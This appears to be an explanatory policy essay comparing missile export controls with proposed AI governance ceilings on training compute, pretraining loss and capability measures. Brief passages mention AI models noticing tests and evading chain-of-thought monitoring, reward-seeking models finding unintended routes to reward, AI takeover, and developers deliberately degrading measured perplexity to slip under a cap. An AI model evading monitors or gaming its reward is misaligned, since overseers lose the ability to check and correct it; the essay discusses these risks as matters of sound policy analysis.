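The January 2025 change was the first of these to cover missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it seem legitimate to relax them for conventionally armed missiles too. He later wrote in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the new memorandum had loosened four key aspects of a policy dating from 1993.

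The memorandum kept some restrictions. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), the United States would generally still not support Category I military missiles for countries outside the regime. The memorandum also ruled out exporting "complete production facilities" with everything needed to make a Category I system independently. That restriction is arguably narrower than the guidelines' ban on exporting Category I production facilities, which doesn't require the facilities to be complete.

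In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to "reevaluate restrictions" on Category I goods and consider supplying some to certain partners, as WorldECR's *Trump orders overhaul of weapons export controls to fast-track foreign sales* (2025) reports. In September, the State Department announced that it would review drone sales much as it reviews sales of piloted fighters. Piloted aircraft had always been the regime's main exception, so this change came close to exempting drones as well. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that the decision opened the way for Saudi Arabia, which is not a member of the regime, to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

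The main argument for these changes is that refusing to sell drones no longer kept countries from getting them. Ford wrote that the old rule left the market to less scrupulous sellers, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an American official who named China and Turkey as competitors. Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, so some of the competition came from within it.

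Some supporters want to go further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that spreading American missiles and drones to selected partners is "part of the solution". In another CSIS article, *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, the former White House space official Sean Wilson says the United States had for decades treated the presumption of denial as a flat policy of denial, even toward close allies. On this view, some of the recent changes only restored flexibility that the guidelines had always allowed.

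That is a reasonable defence of selling to allies with strict export controls of their own. But the objection about precedent still stands, because any member can invoke national discretion, and Russia could use the same reasoning to sell ballistic missiles to its own partners. The danger from the drones themselves is less clear. The Congressional Research Service calls the effect on the spread of weapons uncertain, and notes that 2014 and 2018 reports by RAND, an American research organisation, played down the risk of countries turning drones into cruise missiles.

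The 2026 rules still use the original numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) limits its new exemption to drones that cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The final version, which took effect on 13 August, keeps that limit, according to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says further reforms to American missile export policy "may be appropriate" to help close allies contribute more. A new space policy issued on 20 August gave officials until 18 December to update export controls on launch technology.

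### The programmes that ended

Spector's strongest examples in support of the regime date from roughly its first 15 years. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended the Condor II, their joint ballistic missile project, in 1990. Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up a ballistic missile and a closely related space launcher in 1994. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia eliminated various Category I missiles during the 1990s and early 2000s.

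As Spector acknowledges, outside events helped in nearly every case. After the Cold War, many governments wanted closer economic and military ties with the West. The Gulf War led the UN Security Council to order the destruction of Iraq's missiles. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, and a government that gives up nuclear weapons has less need for missiles to carry them.

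The best evidence that the regime itself mattered is that some countries made concessions to join. South Africa met the American conditions in 1994 and joined the next year. The Arms Control Association reports that Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of admission, which both gained in 1998. In these cases, governments knew from the thresholds exactly which missiles they had to give up. But membership had little to offer countries that didn't want Western approval.

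### The arsenals that grew

Spector describes the growth of five missile arsenals outside the regime as its most serious setback. The arsenals belonged to Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, which was outside the regime until 2016. By 2018 all five countries had ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead 1,200 kilometres, four times the regime's threshold. India had tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 kilometres, and North Korea had tested one that could fly about 8,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the western United States.

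An agreement among suppliers works only while buyers need those suppliers. China was a key contributor to Pakistan's missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, and Iran and North Korea secretly helped each other. Once such countries can make their own missiles, they can also sell them. North Korea became the main source of ballistic missile proliferation, and Iran supplied missile production equipment to Syria.

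Since 1994, each member of the regime has had to consult the others before selling an item that another member has refused to sell. This prevents one member from taking a sale that another turned down, but only if members report their refusals promptly. An American government audit in 2002 found that 65% of members were not reporting refusals on time, according to another Arms Control Association overview. The regime has also been less successful against cruise missiles and drones than against ballistic missiles, according to the same overview.

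### India inside the regime, China outside

India promised in 2008 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime and formally applied for membership in June 2015. Italy blocked the application that October, but India joined in June 2016. The United States requires new members to give up Category I missiles unless they are recognised nuclear-weapon states. India is not recognised as one under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it kept its missiles, as the United States, Russia, Britain and France had.

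Admitting India made sense because it was already a capable manufacturer and its exports would now come under the common policy. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that India may have joined partly to make its long-range missiles seem more legitimate. South Africa had earned membership by giving up a missile programme, so admitting India while it was expanding its own probably made membership less useful as a reward for disarmament.

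China, by contrast, accepted the regime's rules without becoming a member. In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 it pledged to halt missile exports, and in August 2002 it published a control list close to the regime's own. It applied to join in 2004, but the members have not admitted it because Chinese companies kept supplying missile technology to countries such as North Korea. American officials told Spector that China was committed to its controls but could not enforce them across such a large economy. Spector finds that this explanation leaves many questions unanswered after so many years.

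China's adherence still had some effect. The Arms Control Association reported in 2021 that China no longer sold complete missile systems. Its exports had shifted to parts and materials, which are harder to trace and often have civilian uses.

### How a voluntary list entered binding law

Members have no legal duties to one another under the regime, but other authorities have attached legal duties to its list of controlled goods. Companies and governments that the United States sanctions for exporting listed items typically lose American government contracts, aid and arms sales for two years. Israel is exempt from these sanctions because it has promised the United States that it will follow the guidelines.

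The UN Security Council widened the use of the regime's control list, known as the annex. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to control goods related to weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. Cyprus and Iraq adopted the regime's guidelines and annex to meet this obligation. When the Council restricted missile-related trade with North Korea and Iran, it used the annex to define the restricted goods.

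These restrictions were stricter than the regime's own policy. Under that policy, a member may approve the sale of a gyroscope after reviewing the buyer, but the Council prohibited all transfers of listed items to North Korea. The Council's 2015 resolution on Iran required it to approve each transfer, and any permanent member could veto the approval. The annex suited this purpose because specialists had already agreed on its detailed technical definitions, which diplomats would have struggled to write in the time they had to negotiate a resolution. The American decisions on drones did not change the annex, so the definitions in these resolutions stayed the same.

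## Ceilings on AI training compute

AI has no agreed set of technical definitions like the missile regime's annex. But according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), most treaty proposals use training compute as their unit and would regulate any model above a certain threshold.

Compute has some of the merits that tonnage had. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that every model needs compute for training, that a developer can estimate the amount in advance, and that others can verify it afterwards. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit FLOP as a proxy.

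### Two drafts of a ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose the same threshold for new training runs. The two proposals differ in most other respects.

| | 2023 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Systems above 10^24 FLOP | New training above 10^24; further training of existing models above 10^23 |
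| Duties begin at | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Existing models above 10^24 | Banned, including possession and use | Use still allowed |
| What counts as one FLOP | A 32-bit operation | An operation in the format used, or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total |
| Who may change the numbers | A yearly conference of the parties, later an international agency | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

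The 2023 draft would make governments withdraw models that people already use, much as the Washington treaty made navies scrap ships. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, and no treaty can recall those copies. The 2025 draft therefore lets people keep running such models and limits only how much further they can be trained.

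Both drafts set a lower threshold that triggers oversight, but in the 2025 draft it is almost a second ceiling. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit all its code, open its data to inspectors and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient. It treats a run as approved if the supervising agency doesn't answer within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time.

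### Laws that use compute as a trigger

Laws on AI have so far used compute numbers only to trigger duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block.

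In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It again defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state's technology department must review the definition by January 2027 and every year thereafter, but only the legislature can change it. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold.

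None of these laws limits the size of a training run. Under them, a company could train a model with 10^28 FLOP if it did the required testing and reporting. Pistillo and colleagues think thresholds should be used this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer examination, because training compute doesn't track every risk and is only a rough guide to how harmful a model may be.

### What to count

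Drafters of a compute limit must make several choices about what counts toward it, just as naval negotiators had to decide whether a ship's weight included its fuel.

The first concerns the format of the numbers. Chips can do arithmetic with numbers 32, 16 or 8 bits long. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, handles about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The 2023 draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so read literally, it would not count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. If officials converted by length instead, four 8-bit operations would count as one FLOP. The 2025 draft avoids this problem because it counts operations on shorter numbers in full. Biden's order and SB 1047 also counted operations on whole numbers, so a developer couldn't escape them by avoiding floating-point arithmetic.

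Developers also abandon some runs and restart others. The 2025 draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including large searches for the best settings. An abandoned attempt therefore counts as a run and must stay under the limit on its own. The definition doesn't make clear whether the developer must also add the attempt's compute to the final model's total.

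Laws and proposals differ on how to treat post-training. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. SB 1047 would also have created a separate class for models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The 2025 draft applies its limit of 10^23 operations to each post-training run on an older model, so a developer might try to split a large modification into several smaller runs. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, since each run above 10^22 needs their consent.

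Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is harder to classify. Generating the data changes no parameters, so under the 2025 definition it isn't training, however much computation it takes. But the preamble to the EU's act includes that computation in the total.

The hardest case is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and acquires some of its ability with little computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) excludes distilled models from its analysis of how capability depends on training compute, because computation spent elsewhere could distort the result. Under the 2025 draft, models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP could still serve as teachers. The draft's approved list covers ways of generating data, so inspectors could forbid distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP, but not in smaller ones.

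These choices can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^23 operations for pretraining, 0.8 × 10^23 for post-training, 3 × 10^23 to generate synthetic data and 2 × 10^23 on a failed attempt, all in 8-bit arithmetic. The finished model's own training comes to 7.8 × 10^23, which is below the ceiling. Adding the synthetic data raises the total to 1.08 × 10^24, and adding the failed attempt as well raises it to 1.28 × 10^24, both above the ceiling. If officials counted only the model's own training and converted it to 32-bit operations, the total would be just under 2 × 10^23, less than a sixth of the highest count.

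### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Even if FLOPs could be counted perfectly, a fixed ceiling on training compute would allow more capable models every year, because AI developers keep getting more capability from each FLOP. Naval designers also got more out of each ton, but their gains came much more slowly.

Ho and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measured this gain in algorithmic efficiency. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score, C, to training compute, F:

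C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since the models in each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same while b rises by 0.297, ln F must fall by 0.297 / 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

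e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP t years after the starting date achieves as much as a run of 10^24 × 6^t FLOP on the starting date. The equivalent is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 10^26 FLOP after about 2.6 years. To hold capability constant, a government would have to cut the ceiling to a sixth of its level every year.

Other estimates give very different schedules. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies several rates to a ceiling of 10^24.

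| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run is worth after two years | Years until it is worth 10^26 | Ceiling needed after two years to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 9 times | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

Efficiency gains also erode the 2025 draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which is a hundredth of its ceiling. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after 2.6 years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, could produce a model that would have taken 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, equivalent to 16 H100s, could finish such a run in about a week.

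The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, which would mean no gain, to 50, mainly because the three LLaMA generations imply different values of k. The LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the LLaMA 3.1 models a twentyfold gain, and the researchers can't explain the difference. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

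They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, but there is evidence against this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency rose about 3,360-fold in total over roughly a decade, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

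A ceiling that kept training runs small might therefore slow the gains that erode it. But the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is 100,000 times as large as the biggest runs Patel and Han tried, so the slow rate they found may not apply there.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that efficiency gains already allow some frontier models to be trained with less compute than some thresholds specify. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that this total includes post-training and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute.

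In February, Bengio and colleagues had reported that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26. Both statements can be true. "Most" allows for some larger Claude models, as a reply on LessWrong pointed out, and other companies may train differently.

A trigger at 10^26, applied to each model separately, would miss most of the Claude models of 2026. This weakens the argument that efficiency gains do little harm to a threshold used as a filter. If officials set the filter too low, they waste time on harmless models before clearing them, but if efficiency gains leave it too high, they never look at some of the models they most need to examine. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a threshold needs an update procedure, and on these figures the 10^26 triggers already need an update.

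### What a fixed ceiling would still restrain

Compute still matters, even if algorithms matter more than they used to. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and a ceiling would stop that growth. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 points a year on their scale. They estimated that better algorithms alone would raise it by about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A constant ceiling would slow progress by almost half under the central estimate, but across the full range the slowdown could be large or barely noticeable.

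A ceiling of 10^24 would also immediately set back a developer used to training at 10^26. With the average value of k, a hundredfold cut in compute lowers the score by 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77 points, which is 1.4 years of progress at the recent pace.

Limiting compute could slow the search for better algorithms too, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a limit on the size of each training run doesn't limit the number of runs, so a laboratory could use its idle chips for thousands of smaller experiments.

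Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If the ceiling fell sixfold each year, another discovery of that size would offset more than a year of reductions, and it might come with little warning. Under their draft, nobody could try an unapproved technique in a run above 10^22 FLOP, and governments would prohibit some research at any scale. The restrictions also cover methods of selecting and generating data, which matters if Patel and Han are right that data has contributed more than model design.

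Restricting research would be a heavy burden, since governments would have to track thousands of researchers and decide which ideas they may pursue. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, thinks some would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months.

The 2023 draft has no such restrictions and relies on governments to keep lowering the compute limit, which could be politically difficult. When the naval powers failed to agree on an amendment, the old limit stayed in place and restrained them almost as much as before, but an unchanged compute limit gets looser every year. Under the 2025 draft, the United States or China could block any reduction except a temporary emergency one, so if either wanted more capable AI, it would only have to withhold its consent and wait.

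### Computation after training

Barnett would let people run models below the training limit without restriction, on the assumption that these models aren't dangerous. That assumption could fail if a model became dangerous when allowed to reason for long enough. Similarly, the 2023 draft lists new ways of prompting a model among the reasons its limit will have to fall.

Governments would find it much harder to control the running of models than their training. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. Very long reasoning might still need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching under a training ceiling. A model that can do AI research would be a more serious problem, because it could improve algorithms rapidly without any large training run.

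### Capping capabilities work instead of a single run

In November 2026, several researchers proposed limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their chips' time, measured in equivalent hours on a standard chip. In its example, a company initially uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Under the plan, the capabilities share would fall to 20%, and the share that serves customers would rise from 19% to 51%.

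Such a cap would cover much of what a limit on single training runs can miss, including small experiments, synthetic data and the models that a company runs internally to help its researchers. But someone has to decide which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that meets three conditions. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress, this must hold even if companies relabel their work to escape the restriction, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

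The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that this would meet all their conditions, but they want companies to be able to move compute to safety research and outside customers. They therefore exempt some kinds of work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, and would drop those two exemptions if they caused too many disputes. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless. They pay little attention to activities that use hardly any compute.

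Dean and Larsen are similarly strict, counting any computation that improves capabilities even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't precisely define what counts, so their cap could cause the same kind of disputes as the missile regime's test of a buyer's intentions.

In a blog post on the plan, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. Because the cap limits a share and not the total, a company that doubled its stock of chips could also double its capabilities work and still comply.

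## Ceilings on measured AI capability

A fixed ceiling on compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve, but a ceiling on capability would not. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would stay within these limits until they could better understand and monitor what their models do.

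The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints the proposal's central paragraph. Pachocki wants "a certain concrete milestone" and gives one example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to become less reliable and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

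The naval treaties of the 1930s let a party exceed a limit when an outsider built bigger ships. Pachocki's limits would rise when safety research succeeded, so companies would have a reason to do that research. But the proposal doesn't include a figure for the first limit, and OpenAI employees told critics that it wasn't a specific plan yet. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the LessWrong post, doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If that is right, the limit would either last indefinitely or end when the companies settled for weaker evidence.

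### Log-perplexity and OpenAI's figures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that receives "I really like". The tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", the word that actually follows, then does the same for every other token and averages the logarithms:

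L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, measured in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. At those losses, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37% and 47%, respectively (geometric mean).

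Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be. This range is a forecast, not the proposed limit. It is also hard to know where to set a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

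The decline in loss has recently accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would take 2.7 years to reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

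The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz says that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

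### Different tokens, different scores

Every company has its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so the losses of different companies' models are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token and appear closer to any fixed limit.

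Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one model's tokeniser divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67 nats. The first model seems well short of Pachocki's window and the second seems to have passed through it, although both gave the passage the same probability.

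The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of characters, much as the naval powers agreed on standard displacement so that fuel wouldn't distort comparisons. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.20 nats per character. A limit of 0.70 per token for the first company would be equivalent to about 0.58 for the second. OpenAI's employees were therefore right to reply that the adjustment is not hard. Davidmanheim complained that a rival shouldn't have had to explain why a common rule needed adjusting to be fair.

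OpenAI's figures may need the same adjustment. Mowshowitz notes that the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token, so an uncorrected series would understate progress.

A per-character measure still depends on which text is used. Each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, explains that for this reason only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their levels. Even the slopes may differ because of the text, since predictable code leaves less room for improvement. A developer could also lower its model's loss on code by training on more code, without making the model much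 better at anything else.

An outside body could give every company the same test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests a third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. The companies would also have to agree on how much preceding text each model may see.

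### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also has a clear advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because nobody has to keep lowering a loss limit as more efficient algorithms let developers reach a loss of 0.70 with fewer operations.

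Kaplan sees three drawbacks to a cap on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can alter the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a cap would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

The evidence for the first drawback is strong. The table compares losses on OpenAI's code with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, using the figures that oaoage reproduces from Kaplan's reply.

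| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Capability can therefore rise substantially at a fixed loss, through post-training instead of more efficient pretraining.

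The third drawback follows from the first, since companies kept from improving one stage will work harder on the other. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", presumably because a model that learns by earning rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers didn't want. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could probably build even more capable AI despite the cap.

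Pachocki had anticipated part of this. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki's essay names, including progress outside pretraining. Another of the four is that nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A fall in loss from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a twentieth if it is 0.30.

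Lower loss does not always mean better answers, even for a base model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models if that model is more confident. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.51 and always ranks that token first. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 99% in 95 cases out of 100 and 1% in the other five has a loss of only 0.24, but it is wrong 5% of the time. The paper also proves that if a compact model of the usual design predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, it must have very low perplexity on another sequence that it gets wrong.

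### Making a model look worse

To get around a cap on loss, a developer has to make a model seem worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones, and some legitimate research would look similar. For example, training a model to predict several tokens at once could worsen its score on the standard test.

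To catch such tricks, auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures are easier to manipulate.

A cap on loss also leaves companies free to keep improving their algorithms. They would build up methods they had discovered but not used in a large model, and somebody could steal those methods. If the cap ended or a company broke it, capability could rise very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict work on pretraining algorithms as well.

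They still conclude that a simple version of the cap would do more good than harm. It would ban training models with lower perplexity, for at least the next few months. They argue that the time gained is valuable even if some of the delayed progress is made up later, and that companies could amend a weak standard once it existed. Their endorsement is significant because Larsen and Westover have both worked on a rival approach that would limit the share of compute spent on capabilities.

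According to oaoage, Kaplan proposes to measure a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, instead of relying on loss. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to turn into one number that a rival would accept.

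### Capability indices

An index of test results does register what models learn through reinforcement learning. The best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), grew out of the method that Ho and colleagues used to combine many tests into one score per model. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its standard form, the theory gives a model's expected score on a test as:

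P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Statisticians estimate all the values together, so models don't all have to take the same tests. A regulator could keep the same scale while adding harder tests as old ones became too easy.

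However, the scale has no natural unit. Tons and kilotons are defined independently of the agreements that limit them, but a point on the index depends on which tests the compilers included and how they fitted the formula. The estimates are also imprecise. In data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could have said with confidence whether it complied with a limit of 155.

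Progress has also sped up at different times on the index than in loss. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index, the ECI, rose almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* attributes the faster progress to reasoning models. Over a similar period, OpenAI's loss, by Mowshowitz's reading, hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own index.

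METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use a long written answer, and improving at this can raise test scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way at first and mainly in prediction later.

The index can also mislead about the pace of the whole industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that the speed-up of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025, perhaps because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. On this account, anyone who based a limit on the industry's trend would have misjudged when each company would reach it.

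### Time horizons

METR's main measure of AI capability uses an easily understood unit, hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then fitted a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

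Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes in early 2025 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At this pace horizons grow about tenfold a year, so developers would reach a ceiling set at twice the current level in less than four months.

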